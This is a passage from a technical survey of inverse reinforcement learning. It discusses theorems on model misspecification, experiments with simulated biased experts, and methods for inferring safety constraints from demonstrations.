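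The bound on the squared error in θ is linear in D, and D grows roughly with the square of a small error in the predicted probabilities. If the model predicts a 50% chance of slowing and the driver slows 55% of the time, D is about 0.005. If the driver slows 60% of the time, D is about 0.020. Doubling the error in the predicted probabilities therefore roughly doubles the permitted error in θ, so a more accurate model of the person gives a better guarantee about the reward.

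### What the assumptions exclude

The guarantee is weaker when c is small. Suppose a driver slows with probability p = 1/(1 + e^{−θ}), for which the curvature is p(1 − p). If θ lies between −1 and 1, c is about 0.2 and the factor 2/c is about 10. If θ can be as high as 5, where the driver slows 99.3% of the time, c falls to 0.0066 and the factor rises to about 300. A nearly perfect expert reveals little about how strong a preference is, so even a slight error in the model can change the estimate a lot.

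If two features always occur together, like the blind corner and its speed-limit sign, only the sum of their weights affects the probability of slowing. The likelihood is then flat in one direction, so c is zero and the theorem doesn't apply. Hong and colleagues set this ambiguity aside as a separate question from the model's accuracy, but Skalse and Abate object that it arises in most real problems.

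Log-concavity can also fail for ordinary reasons. It roughly requires that once an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, it never becomes more attractive again. In a small grid described by Hong and colleagues, going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. Seeing someone go up would then point to two separate ranges of θ.

Hong and colleagues also derived bounds for the two errors that Skalse and Abate later studied. If the expert's beliefs about the dynamics differ from the observer's by at most Δ, summed over the possible outcomes of an action, then

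$$D \le \frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta$$

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward in absolute value. For a wrong discount factor, the bound is also proportional to the error. The constants are large. With four actions, γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1 point, misjudging a risk by half a percentage point gives Δ = 0.01 and allows D to be as high as 8. With c = 0.2, the squared error in θ could then be 80, which guarantees nothing if θ only ranges from −1 to 1. To guarantee a squared error of 0.01, the observer would need to know the expert's beliefs about risks to within about one in a million. These are upper limits, and in Hong and colleagues' own experiments, which the next section covers, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

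### Why both sets of theorems are right

The limit R_max explains much of the apparent contradiction. In Skalse and Abate's construction, the rewards have to grow, relative to the differences that affect behaviour, as the error shrinks. A risk that was wrong by 0.01 percentage points needed a gap of 200,000 points to reverse a decision. If all rewards lie between -1,000 and 1,000 points, the same error changes the average reward of a single action by at most 0.2 points. That can reverse a choice between two nearly equal actions, but not between two that differ by 8 points. So a small error does little harm if the observer can rule out enormous rewards that almost cancel.

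The two groups of researchers also compare rewards differently. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between lists of parameters, which is tiny for the two nearly indifferent drivers, while Skalse and Abate compare rankings of policies, which are opposite for them. The choice of measure matters most when someone uses the inferred reward in a new environment. Hong and colleagues' theorem shows that the parameters will be close, but they acknowledge that some environments would amplify even small differences between the inferred and true rewards, so the theorem doesn't limit the regret there.

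As in the last section, restricting the possible rewards may remove some of Skalse and Abate's negative results. If a set of simple rewards contains the true one with 95% probability, and the program always chooses from that set, then any guarantee that holds within the set holds with at least 95% probability overall. But we can't get that 95% from the recordings. The engineer in the earlier example, who describes roads only by corners and open stretches, may find that a single pair of weights fits best and that the likelihood falls sharply as the weights move away from it. Neither weight refers to pedestrians, though, so no reward in that set could be the driver's.

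## Experiments in which the true reward is known

Theorems show how badly a wrong model of the expert could distort an inferred reward. To find out how badly it usually does, researchers must compare the inferred reward with the true one, which they can't do with real people. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) explains why. Experimenters could ask volunteers what their rewards are, but they would have to make assumptions about the volunteers' biases to interpret the answers, and a mistake in those assumptions would go unnoticed. Experimenters also can't give a volunteer one bias and remove all the others.

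Most studies therefore simulate the expert. The experimenter writes a reward function, computes how someone with that reward and a chosen bias would act, and gives an IRL program only the resulting behaviour. The experimenter then measures the error by comparing the inferred reward with the original, and repeats the procedure with a stronger bias to see how the error grows. The method can't show whether real people have the chosen biases, or how strongly.

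### Temptation and closed restaurants

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote an IRL program that allows for false beliefs and weak self-control. Its simulated diners walk through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Like Alice in the last section, the diners discount hyperbolically, dividing the value of a meal d steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets how strongly they discount.

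Suppose k is 1, donuts are worth 10 points, and the café is worth 15 but lies two steps beyond the donut shop. Six steps before the shop, donuts are worth 10/7 = 1.4 to the diner and the café is worth 15/9 = 1.7, so the diner heads for the café. At the shop's door, donuts are worth 10 and the café only 15/3 = 5, so the diner goes in. A *naive* diner doesn't foresee this change, while a *sophisticated* diner does and takes a longer route to stay away from the donuts.

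The program tries many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and random noise, and computes the probability of the observed walk under each one. If a diner heads for the café and then turns into the donut shop, the program infers that the diner is either naive or very erratic. A naive diner must prefer the café to donuts, but not by enough to resist them. If a diner takes a roundabout route to the café and the noodle shop is closed, the program also allows for the possibility that the diner wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

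In one test, a diner ate donuts twice and went to the café once. The program gave a 59% probability that the diner preferred the café, while a version that did not model temptation inferred a preference for donuts. The study had no true reward for comparison, so Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people. Of these, 54% (27 people) chose the café, which is too close to an even split to be strong support. In a separate test, people wrote their own explanations of single walks, and their three most common kinds of explanation were also the program's top three. The program's interpretations therefore resemble people's, but both could be wrong.

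### When a bias reveals more than good judgement

Chan and colleagues generated biased experts systematically. A rational expert computes the value of each state from the Bellman equation,

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

where P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Changing one part of the equation produces an expert with one bias.

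| Part changed | Change | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum | A weighted average that favours better actions | Random errors |
| P | Likely outcomes look more certain, or good ones look likelier | Illusion of control, or optimism |
| R | Losses count for more than gains | Loss aversion |
| The sum of R and γV | Roughly, the larger of the present and future rewards | Caring only about the best moment |
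| γ | A lower value, or a plan of only a few steps | Shortsightedness |

The first experiment used 20 random environments with ten states each. In each environment, three states had a reward that could take one of four values, which makes 64 possible reward functions. The program was given the expert's exact bias and computed the probability of each reward function. It was scored by *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the true reward function. The program scores 0 if it assigns that function a probability of 1, and log 64, or about 4.16, if it treats all 64 as equally likely.

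With recordings of 30 steps, the program learned more from a biased expert than from a rational one at some strength of every bias except loss aversion. Optimism gave the best result. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made the inference worse.

A rational expert often does the same thing whatever the reward. In a small grid with a dangerous hole, a rational expert detours to a distant reward of 4 points whether a nearer reward is worth 1 point or nothing. An expert who plans only five steps ahead goes to the nearer one if it is worth 1 point, which reveals its value.

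Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated road merge with four possible rewards. In the table below, similarity is the cosine of the angle between the true and inferred weights, so 1 means they agree up to scale. The last column gives the true reward a car received when it planned with the inferred one.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss (guessing scores 1.386) | Similarity of inferred reward | Normalised return |
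|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four rewards, so the program learned almost nothing about which reward the driver had. A shortsighted driver who cared enough about speed overtook by leaving the road, which revealed that preference. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to demonstrate tasks shortsightedly to help a robot, although doing so would be dangerous in this example. The bottom row also shows that a program can score well despite a bad inference, since the return was 0.856 when the similarity was only 0.350.

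### The cost of assuming the wrong bias

These benefits depend on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the program assume a Boltzmann-rational expert regardless of the real bias, the inference could be worse than ignoring the behaviour. A wrong model can do this by making the program confident in a wrong reward. If the program gives the true reward a probability of 0.1%, its log loss is 6.9, compared with 4.16 for a program that has observed no behaviour.

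In the grid, for example, an expert who plans at most four steps ahead walks to the reward at the bottom because the one at the top is more than four steps away. The program assumes that the expert considered both, so it infers that the top reward can't be much larger.

Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often worked much better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. So did confusing two kinds of shortsightedness, such as planning only a fixed number of steps ahead and discounting the future too heavily. An engineer may not need an exact model of a person, but would need to know roughly which mistakes the person makes.

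### Learning the bias from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn those mistakes from behaviour. They trained a neural network to act as the expert's planner, taking a map and a reward and returning a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out learning the planner and the reward together without further assumptions, so Shah and colleagues tried two. In one version, they gave the program the rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 demonstrations. In the other, they gave it no rewards but first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, and the program then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

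The task was to move through 14-by-14 mazes in which seven squares carried rewards and moves sometimes did not go as intended. The 12 simulated experts were one optimal expert and five with different biases, each with and without random errors. The score was the true reward earned by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

| How the program models the expert | Average over 12 experts | Optimal expert | Boltzmann-rational expert | Naive discounter with random errors |
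|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes an optimal expert | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 | 52.8 |
| Assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 | 77.3 |
| Learns the planner, with some rewards known | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 | 98.5 |
| Learns the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 | 75.8 |
| Learns the planner from scratch | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Learning the bias helped on average. But the network could plan only approximately, and replacing it with an exact planner raised the score for the optimal expert to 98.1%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning outweighed the gain from learning the bias. Their full results are more favorable to learning the bias, because the exact planner averaged only 71.9% over all 12 experts. It scored 8.7% with the Boltzmann-rational expert, whose errors it did not account for.

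The network that learned from scratch predicted behaviour best, although its inferred rewards were nearly worthless. It predicted 72% of the optimal expert's actions in mazes with the same rewards and new walls, while the exact planner, which inferred the best rewards, predicted 26%. Accuracy is an imperfect measure here because several actions are often equally good, but the contrast supports Christiano's warning that a model can predict a person well without identifying what the person wants.

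### Small errors, and a bias taken from human play

Chan and colleagues, like Shah and colleagues, mostly studied large errors in the model of the expert. Hong and colleagues, whose theorem limits the error in the inferred reward when that model is nearly right, increased the model's error gradually. Their experts moved through three small grids containing lava, a nearby waypoint worth 1 point and a more distant goal worth 3. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The program had to infer only the value of the goal, from 64 candidates between 1 and 4.

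An expert who underestimated the chance of straying off course headed for the goal past the lava, and a shortsighted expert settled for the waypoint. In both cases, the error in the inferred value shrank as the expert's behaviour got closer to the model's predictions, and small differences in behaviour caused only small errors.

They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game where the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The unknown was the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated experts misjudged how strongly the engines would push the craft sideways, and others had not finished learning the game.

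Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing a version with simpler controls. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy on the pooled recordings by behaviour cloning and used it as the expert. They gave the program a series of models that mixed the cloned policy with a near-optimal one. The error in the inferred position shrank as the cloned policy's share grew, and no small error in the model caused a large error in the reward.

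The researchers set the task in this experiment, so the true reward is known, and the bias comes from real people. It is still an easy test, because the cloned policy blends ten players into one expert and leaves out any behaviour that cloning failed to capture. Each model in the series is also a direct step towards the right answer, whereas a new psychological theory could correct one error and introduce another.

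### The options the expert did not have

The observer of the driver whose brakes failed was wrong about the driver's options, not the driver's judgement. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies this kind of error. In one example, a shopper notices only the expensive peanuts because their packaging is flashy. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper packet infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

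They tested such errors in four 20-by-20 grids with patches of lava, where reaching the goal was worth 2 points. The simulated expert picked the best path from a limited set, and the program assumed the expert had chosen from a different set. Regret here is the loss compared with a program given the expert's real options, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

| Could the expert take the best path? | The program's assumed set of paths | Mean regret over 24 trials |
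|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options the expert lacked | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options the expert lacked | 0.228 |
| No | Does both | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, because the mistake usually didn't change the program's best policy. But the largest loss in the bottom row was 24.7 points, more than 12 times the value of the goal.

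The bottom row is dangerous because the expert's choice can be the worst option the program considers. Suppose a driver must choose between two flooded roads, one with 40 metres of water and the other with 50, and takes the first. An observer who thinks the other road was dry will infer that the driver likes water. Freedman and colleagues recommend assuming too many options rather than too few, since an observer who also considered the road with 50 metres would see that the driver had avoided something worse.

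Most of these sets were random, but one test modeled a plausible human habit. The expert considered only paths that ended at the goal, because people tend to take "goal" to mean the end. The program's set also included a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The program inferred the wrong reward from the expert's long walk through lava, with a regret of 0.666.

### How human recordings differ

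Simulated experts may also lack habits that their designers did not think to include. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents with variants of adversarial methods such as GAIL. They had recordings from both a human operator and a program trained by reinforcement learning for two tasks, in which a simulated robot hand opened a door or hammered a nail.

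The best design depended on the source of the recordings. With the program's recordings, the reward formula from adversarial IRL worked best, and showing the classifier the expert's actions as well as the states helped. With the human recordings, GAIL's formula worked better, and showing the actions made results worse. The adversarial IRL formula can penalise a copy without limit for entering a state that the expert never visited. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this is too strict when an exact match with the human is impossible.

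An exact match may have been impossible because the operator decided when to stop, while the copy always had to continue for 200 steps. People may also pause to think, which a program trained by reinforcement learning doesn't need to do. In the door task, the official reward was highest with the door fully open, but the operator might stop slightly earlier. So even when researchers set the task, a person may pursue a slightly different reward. Two tasks are too few to support a general rule about design, but they show that success with simulated experts may not carry over to people.

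### Looking inside a learned reward

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, examined what learned rewards depend on. They trained neural networks on the true reward for each recorded step, which is an easier learning problem than IRL. In one task, an agent earned 1 point for covering a goal square, which appeared in one of two corners. Because the agent hides the goal by standing on it, the network learned to give about 1 point whenever no goal was visible. When the researchers erased the goal from the picture, the network still gave nearly a full point.

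They then put goals in both corners. The network's scores were now wrong, at about zero for reaching a goal and slightly below zero elsewhere. But reaching a goal still scored highest, and agents trained on these scores did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues point out that these agents would no longer do well if the map contained an object that removed every goal, because the learned reward would send them straight to it.

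In the Atari game Seaquest, the learned reward relied mainly on the score display. With the display hidden, its output became much noisier, and agents trained on it scored 540 points, compared with 934 for agents trained on the true reward. The inspection methods showed which parts of the input affected the network's output, but couldn't be used to predict whether a change in that output would change an agent's behaviour. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, address part of this problem by converting a reward into a simpler equivalent one before displaying it. They found that this often makes the reward much easier to understand.

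### Learning from several imperfect experts

Newer work drops the assumption that anyone in the recordings acts optimally. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask the engineer to state a limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far each expert k falls short of the best policy. Their program keeps only the rewards R that satisfy

$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi_k) \le \epsilon_k$$

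for every expert, where $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected reward of policy π under R (on a scale where the shortfall is at most 1). Each new expert can rule out more rewards, even if that expert performs poorly.

The experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that work as shortcuts. In the harder case, each expert knew only one portal and walked past the rest. The error was how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy under the inferred reward. As the number of experts rose from one to 20, the error fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while the error of a maximum entropy method fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. The maximum entropy method pools the recordings and tends to assign more reward to common behaviour, and 19 of the 20 experts walked past any given portal.

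A reward that gave every policy the same score would have an error of zero on this measure and satisfy every limit. Kim and colleagues avoid choosing such a reward by selecting the one that scores the experts furthest above a policy known to be poor. They also trained a small language model on examples from five experts, each of whom could use only one of five arithmetic tools. The learned scores were higher for a correct answer than for a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, against 32% for the maximum entropy method. The guarantees hold only if the stated limits are right. A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward, and Kim and colleagues offer only a rule of thumb for setting limits when they are unknown.

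In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) question another common assumption, that each action has one fixed reward. Suppose one road always gives a driver a reward of −1, and another gives −100 on one trip in 100 and 0 otherwise. Both average −1, so a method that matches averages can't tell them apart. But the worst 5% of trips average −1 on the first road and −20 on the second.

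Wu and colleagues infer a probability distribution for each reward. For every possible total reward, their program compares the expert's chance of falling below it with the copy's. In the main experiments, the program trains the copy to improve its worst 5% of outcomes. They report that the method recovers informative reward distributions from synthetic data and from recordings of animal behaviour and brain signals.

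### Why the results are milder than the theorems

Skalse and Abate proved that an arbitrarily small error about risks or discounting can produce a badly wrong reward, but Hong and colleagues introduced both kinds of error and found no such effect. This is mainly because their candidate rewards did not include the very large, nearly cancelling rewards that the worst cases depend on. In the grid experiment, the program could choose only a goal value between 1 and 4, so its error could not exceed 2 points.

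The results also depend on the test. Most of these studies evaluated the inferred reward in the environment where the expert had acted, but the theorems with the worst results apply when the environment changes. Errors in the inferred reward may also have mattered little in some tasks. In Shah and colleagues' mazes, a program that assumed the expert was optimal scored 83% to 88% when the expert was biased but made no random errors. They suggest that an expert who eventually reaches the best square reveals its location, and the program can then earn almost all the available reward without knowing what the other squares are worth.

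Large errors also occurred in the experiments. The same assumption scored 8.5% with a Boltzmann-rational expert, and learning the planner from scratch failed almost completely, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem suggests it would. Some summary statistics also obscure rare failures. In Freedman and colleagues' trials, the median loss was zero, but the largest was 24.7 points.

Researchers who simulated an expert usually included the true reward among the program's candidates. Hong and colleagues' program started from the correct assumption that the expert wanted to reach a goal, and only had to estimate how much. An engineer who records real drivers can't be sure that the candidates include the drivers' true reward.

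## Experiments on learning what an expert avoids

Many of the simulated experts in the last section made mistakes, and some of those mistakes helped the program infer what the experts wanted. Competent people reveal less about what they want in the situations where safety matters most, because they almost never come near a disaster.

### A puddle or a cliff

Suppose an expert in a three-by-three grid wants to get from the bottom left corner to the bottom right and loses 0.1 points with each step. The direct route takes two steps and crosses the square between the corners, but the expert always goes through the middle row, which takes four steps. If the square is a puddle with a penalty of 1 point, the expert loses 1.2 points on the direct route and 0.4 on the detour. If it is a cliff edge with a penalty of 1,000 points, the expert takes the same detour. The detour is better whenever the penalty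 is more than 0.2 points, the amount lost on the two extra steps.

Suppose a robot has to cross a larger grid, where the detour takes 14 steps and loses 1.4 points. If the robot has inferred that the square is a puddle, it takes the short way, which it expects to lose only 1.2 points. If the square is really a cliff edge, the robot falls off.

The expert never enters the top row either, because it is out of the way. The recording shows no visits to the top row or the cliff edge, so an observer can't tell from the visits alone whether an untried move was forbidden, useless or unnecessary.

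An expert who makes random errors would eventually reveal how severe the danger is, but it could take far too long. With β = 5, a Boltzmann-rational expert in the small grid steps into a puddle worth −1 on about 2% of walks. If the square is worth −3, the rate falls to about one walk in a million, so no realistic recording would be long enough to distinguish −3 from −1,000.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) also notes that expert demonstrations alone can't show the intention to avoid danger. Its method uses observations of someone who is still learning the task. The learner's mistakes are informative, but a learner who discovers a danger by making a mistake, such as falling off a cliff, has already been harmed.

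### Carefulness as evidence

People also change how they move when they are near a danger. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (Hanslope and Aitchison, 2023) gives the example of an operator who slows a robot when it works close to a person. Young animals learn to fear a predator from a parent's reaction, without seeing the predator catch anything.

Hanslope and Aitchison built a four-by-six grid with a cliff along one side and a goal at the end of the cliff. For each move, the expert chooses a direction and a level of care, c. The move goes as intended with probability $1 - 2^{-c}$ and otherwise goes in a random direction. Each level of care adds the same penalty, k, to the move.

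To see why care reveals severity, let P be the penalty for falling and q the chance that a random move beside the cliff goes over the edge. If we ignore the time that harmless slips waste, the expected loss from one move is

$$kc + qP\,2^{-c}$$

Each extra level of care halves the risk, so the expert adds levels until the next one would save less than k. An expert who stops at level c therefore reveals that

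$$2^{c} < \frac{qP}{k} \le 2^{c+1}$$

With k = 0.1 and q = ¼, the expert chooses care level 1 when the penalty is 1 point and level 11 when it is 1,000. An observer can infer the penalty to within a factor of two from the level of care, without ever seeing the expert fall.

For comparison, Hanslope and Aitchison ran a maximum entropy method on 10,000 simulated walks in which the expert couldn't vary the level of care. The method is guaranteed to find the right reward with unlimited data, but here it located the cliff and the goal and greatly underestimated the penalty for falling. When the simulated expert could choose among 14 levels of care, 100 walks were enough to recover how severe the penalty was. One of the two researchers then played ten rounds of a game version of the task, holding down an arrow key for longer to move more carefully. The program again inferred a severe penalty, although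 the inferred rewards varied considerably.

The experiment shows that the idea can work, but only on an easy version of the problem. The player entered the level of care directly, and the program was given the effect of each level on safety. On a road, a program would have to estimate care from something like speed, which Hanslope and Aitchison leave to future work. The comparison with the maximum entropy method is also uneven, because that method used a different algorithm and a grid where moves always went as intended.

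Even a perfect measurement of care would only give the ratio of the penalty to the burden of being careful. A driver with a free afternoon loses little by taking a corner slowly, so a program that assumes the driver is in a hurry will overestimate the danger the driver sees. Care also reflects only the dangers the expert believes in, whether or not they are real.

### Inferring a constraint from a sacrifice

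A program can also set aside the question of how bad a danger is and infer only that the expert treats it as off limits. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, review methods of this kind. These assume that the expert solves the problem

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \epsilon$$

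Here r is a reward that the engineer already knows, and c is a cost that the program has to infer. If ε is zero, the constraint is *hard* and the expert never incurs the cost. If ε is above zero, the constraint is *soft* and allows an occasional violation. For a hard constraint, the procedure has three steps:

1. Find the best policy for the known reward, ignoring any constraints.
2. Compare its paths with the expert's. Where the policy earns more by going somewhere the expert never goes, mark that place as forbidden.
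3. Find the best policy that respects everything marked so far, and return to step 2 until its paths match the expert's.

In the small grid, the program first takes the short way and loses 0.2 points, while the expert loses 0.4. The known reward can't explain why the expert gave up the extra 0.2 points, so the program forbids the square in between. Its next policy takes the detour, as the expert did, and the program stops. It leaves the top row open because going through it would have made the expert lose more points than the detour did.

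In the maximum entropy version, the probability of a permitted path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. If the expert can choose only between the short way and the detour, the detour has a probability of 45% without a constraint, and ten detours in a row have a probability of about one in 3,000. Forbidding the square raises the probability of those ten detours to 1. Forbidding every place the expert didn't visit would explain the recording just as well, so these methods also penalise the number of forbidden places.

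The known reward separates forbidden moves from unnecessary ones. In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the exact rule for costs that fit the expert's behaviour. An untaken action must have a higher cost than the expert's own action if it would have earned more reward, but otherwise it need not.

The program therefore finds only the dangers on routes that would otherwise have tempted the expert. If the top row of the grid contains a second cliff, the program does not mark it as off limits, and a robot whose goal is in that row gets no warning.

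Kim, Swamy and colleagues address this in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* by combining several tasks. A kitchen robot should not break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table, and the expert avoids different shortcuts in each task. Liu and colleagues also describe a method by Lindner and others that treats all behaviour outside combinations of the demonstrations as unsafe. This method would avoid the second cliff without knowing the expert's reward, but it may perform very badly on a new task.

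Hard constraints also have a drawback, because they don't represent how bad a violation would be. A robot that learns such a constraint from watching someone walk around a puddle won't step in one, even to get out of a cyclist's way.

### Whether a penalty can replace a constraint

Constraint inference is awkward to run because the program has to adjust the policy, the cost c and the cost's weight λ together. The policy maximises r − λc, where r is the known reward, so a program could use ordinary IRL to learn the whole term −λc as a correction to r. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposed this and found that it worked at least as well as the more complicated methods on several simulated control tasks.

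Yue and colleagues confirmed that the shortcut needs fewer samples. Their upper bound is larger for constraint inference by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when γ = 0.9. They then asked what happens when the task changes.

In their example, one path earns 2 points but crosses an unsafe place, and another earns 1 point and is safe. The expert takes the safe path. A penalty of 1.1 points on the unsafe place explains this, because it reduces the first path to 0.9. Suppose a change in the task then raises the first path to 2.1 points and lowers the second to 0.9. With the penalty, the unsafe path is worth 1.0, against 0.9 for the safe one, so the program takes the unsafe path. A program that had learned a hard constraint would still refuse. A penalty of 1,000 points would also have kept the program off the unsafe path, but the expert's choice gave no reason to prefer 1,000 to 1.1.

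The experiments used four small grids with obstacles. In the original grids, reaching the goal earned 1 point and 5% of moves were random. In the changed versions, the goal was worth between 2 and 15 points and 10% of moves were random. The penalty method learned faster in the original grids but produced unsafe policies in the changed ones. The constraint method's violations in the changed grids fell to zero, and its rewards approached the expert's. Raising the goal's reward makes a penalty carried over from the original grids relatively smaller, which put the penalty method at a disadvantage. But an engineer who reuses a penalty in a new task faces the same problem.

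Yue and colleagues proved the guarantee only for hard constraints, and only for dangers that are tempting in both the old task and the new one. A soft constraint behaves more like a penalty because a change in the dynamics can outweigh it, but it still withstands changes in the reward better than a penalty does.

### Constraints that depend on the vehicle

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, found another obstacle to reusing a constraint. A careful driver avoids hitting a tree and also avoids every state from which hitting it is inevitable. The recording contains neither kind of state, so the program forbids both. Control engineers call this larger set a "backward reachable tube".

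The forbidden set depends on the vehicle. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can slow by 5 metres per second every second needs 40 metres to stop. If a fallen tree blocks the road, the last 40 metres before the tree are forbidden at that speed. A car with brakes twice as strong needs only 20 metres, so a constraint learned from the first car makes it too cautious. A car with weaker brakes has to start braking before it reaches the 40-metre boundary, and a program that doesn't account for this will brake too late.

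Qadri and colleagues tested the theory with a simulated car and a round obstacle, using about 200 demonstrations with different starting points and goals. For a sluggish car, the inferred constraint resembled the larger set of states from which a crash is unavoidable. For an agile car, it was close to the obstacle, because the car can turn away at the last moment. They point out that most earlier experiments used agile systems, which made it look as if the program had found the true constraint. The grids that Yue and colleagues used are probably agile systems too, since an agent there can usually turn away from an obstacle one square before it.

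The choice of test may also partly explain an early success with transfer. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) learned constraints from a simulated four-legged robot and reused them on the same robot with two legs disabled and on a simple point-like robot. Both performed as well as an expert. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning constraints from several vehicles with different dynamics and forbidding only the states that all of them avoided. The forbidden region would then match the tree itself more closely.

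### Human demonstrations in simulated tasks

In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) tested several of these methods on human demonstrations. Their own method, SafeQIL, trains a classifier to estimate the probability φ(s) that a state belongs among those the expert visited, and doesn't infer an explicit constraint. The program earns the known task reward in familiar states and log φ(s) in unfamiliar ones. This logarithm is −0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and −4.6 for 0.01. SafeQIL also uses the values of demonstrated states to cap the estimated value of an unfamiliar state. The aim is to discourage the program from entering unfamiliar states without making it helpless once it has entered one.

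They recorded 40 demonstrations by keyboard for each of four simulated tasks. The table gives the average safety cost per run, with the task reward in brackets. The first column of results is for ordinary reinforcement learning, which had no information about safety. VICRL is a constraint-inference method that estimates a probability distribution over possible constraints.

| Task | No safety information | GAIL | VICRL | SafeQIL | Human |
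|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 49.2 (27.5) | 44.8 (7.2) | 63.0 (21.9) | 34.2 (5.3) | 0 (11.4) |
| Circle inside a boundary | 392.2 (58.8) | 34.0 (11.9) | 5.5 (26.3) | 29.3 (27.1) | 0 (24.3) |
| Press a button | 299.3 (19.5) | 98.2 (0.1) | 34.7 (−14.1) | 70.1 (−3.8) | 0 (14.1) |
| Push an object | 245.4 (1.5) | 88.0 (0.8) | 55.8 (−9.1) | 57.2 (−0.6) | 0 (7.5) |

SafeQIL reduced the safety cost by 30% to 92% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. VICRL had a lower average cost than SafeQIL in three of the four tasks, although Papadopoulos and Vouros conclude that SafeQIL consistently lowers costs compared with constraint inference. SafeQIL got higher rewards than VICRL on the button and pushing tasks, though both methods ended with negative rewards there. The human operator completed all four tasks without a violation. No program came close to that, except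 perhaps VICRL on the circling task, where the only danger was a boundary.

When Papadopoulos and Vouros removed SafeQIL's penalty for unfamiliar states in the first task, the cost rose to 45.0. Removing the ceiling on values lowered the average cost to 29.0, but the results varied much more between training runs.

When the researchers trained the programs on two, four and eight times as many demonstrations in two of the tasks, nearly every method tended to become less safe or less effective. They suspect that the operator's habits drifted over several days, so that the demonstrations contained conflicting actions in similar states. A program that fits a single boundary to such data may put it in the wrong place. Many of the theorems in earlier sections assume a single fixed expert, and this assumption may not hold when a person records demonstrations over a week.

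### Tasks that could supply what these methods need

Most constraint methods need a known reward, and any error in that reward can lead to a false rule. For example, if an engineer assumes that drivers always want to save time, and a driver slows down on a coast road to enjoy the view, the program will infer that driving fast there is forbidden. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) instead infers the task reward and the constraint together. It attributes as much of the behaviour as possible to a task reward from a family the engineer chooses, and treats the remainder as the constraint. A family that leaves out scenery would still produce the same false rule.

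The demonstrations also have to be safe. This is a reasonable requirement for an operator steering a slow robot with a joystick, but it is harder to meet in traffic, as the collisions in the first section's simulator study showed.

Most of the methods learn by trying out policies, which violate the unknown constraint until the program has inferred it. SafeQIL and VICRL did this in simulation, where a collision does no harm. Methods that learn from a fixed dataset avoid this trial and error, but the dataset usually has to include some possibly unsafe behaviour. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) use only safe demonstrations in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. Their program learns from these how the robot moves, then generates small changes to the expert's path that would have earned more reward. Since the expert didn't make these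 changes, the program treats them as examples of forbidden behaviour. In simulated robot tasks, this recovered constraints better than existing methods for fixed datasets. The generated changes stay near the demonstrations, so the method has little information about constraints elsewhere.

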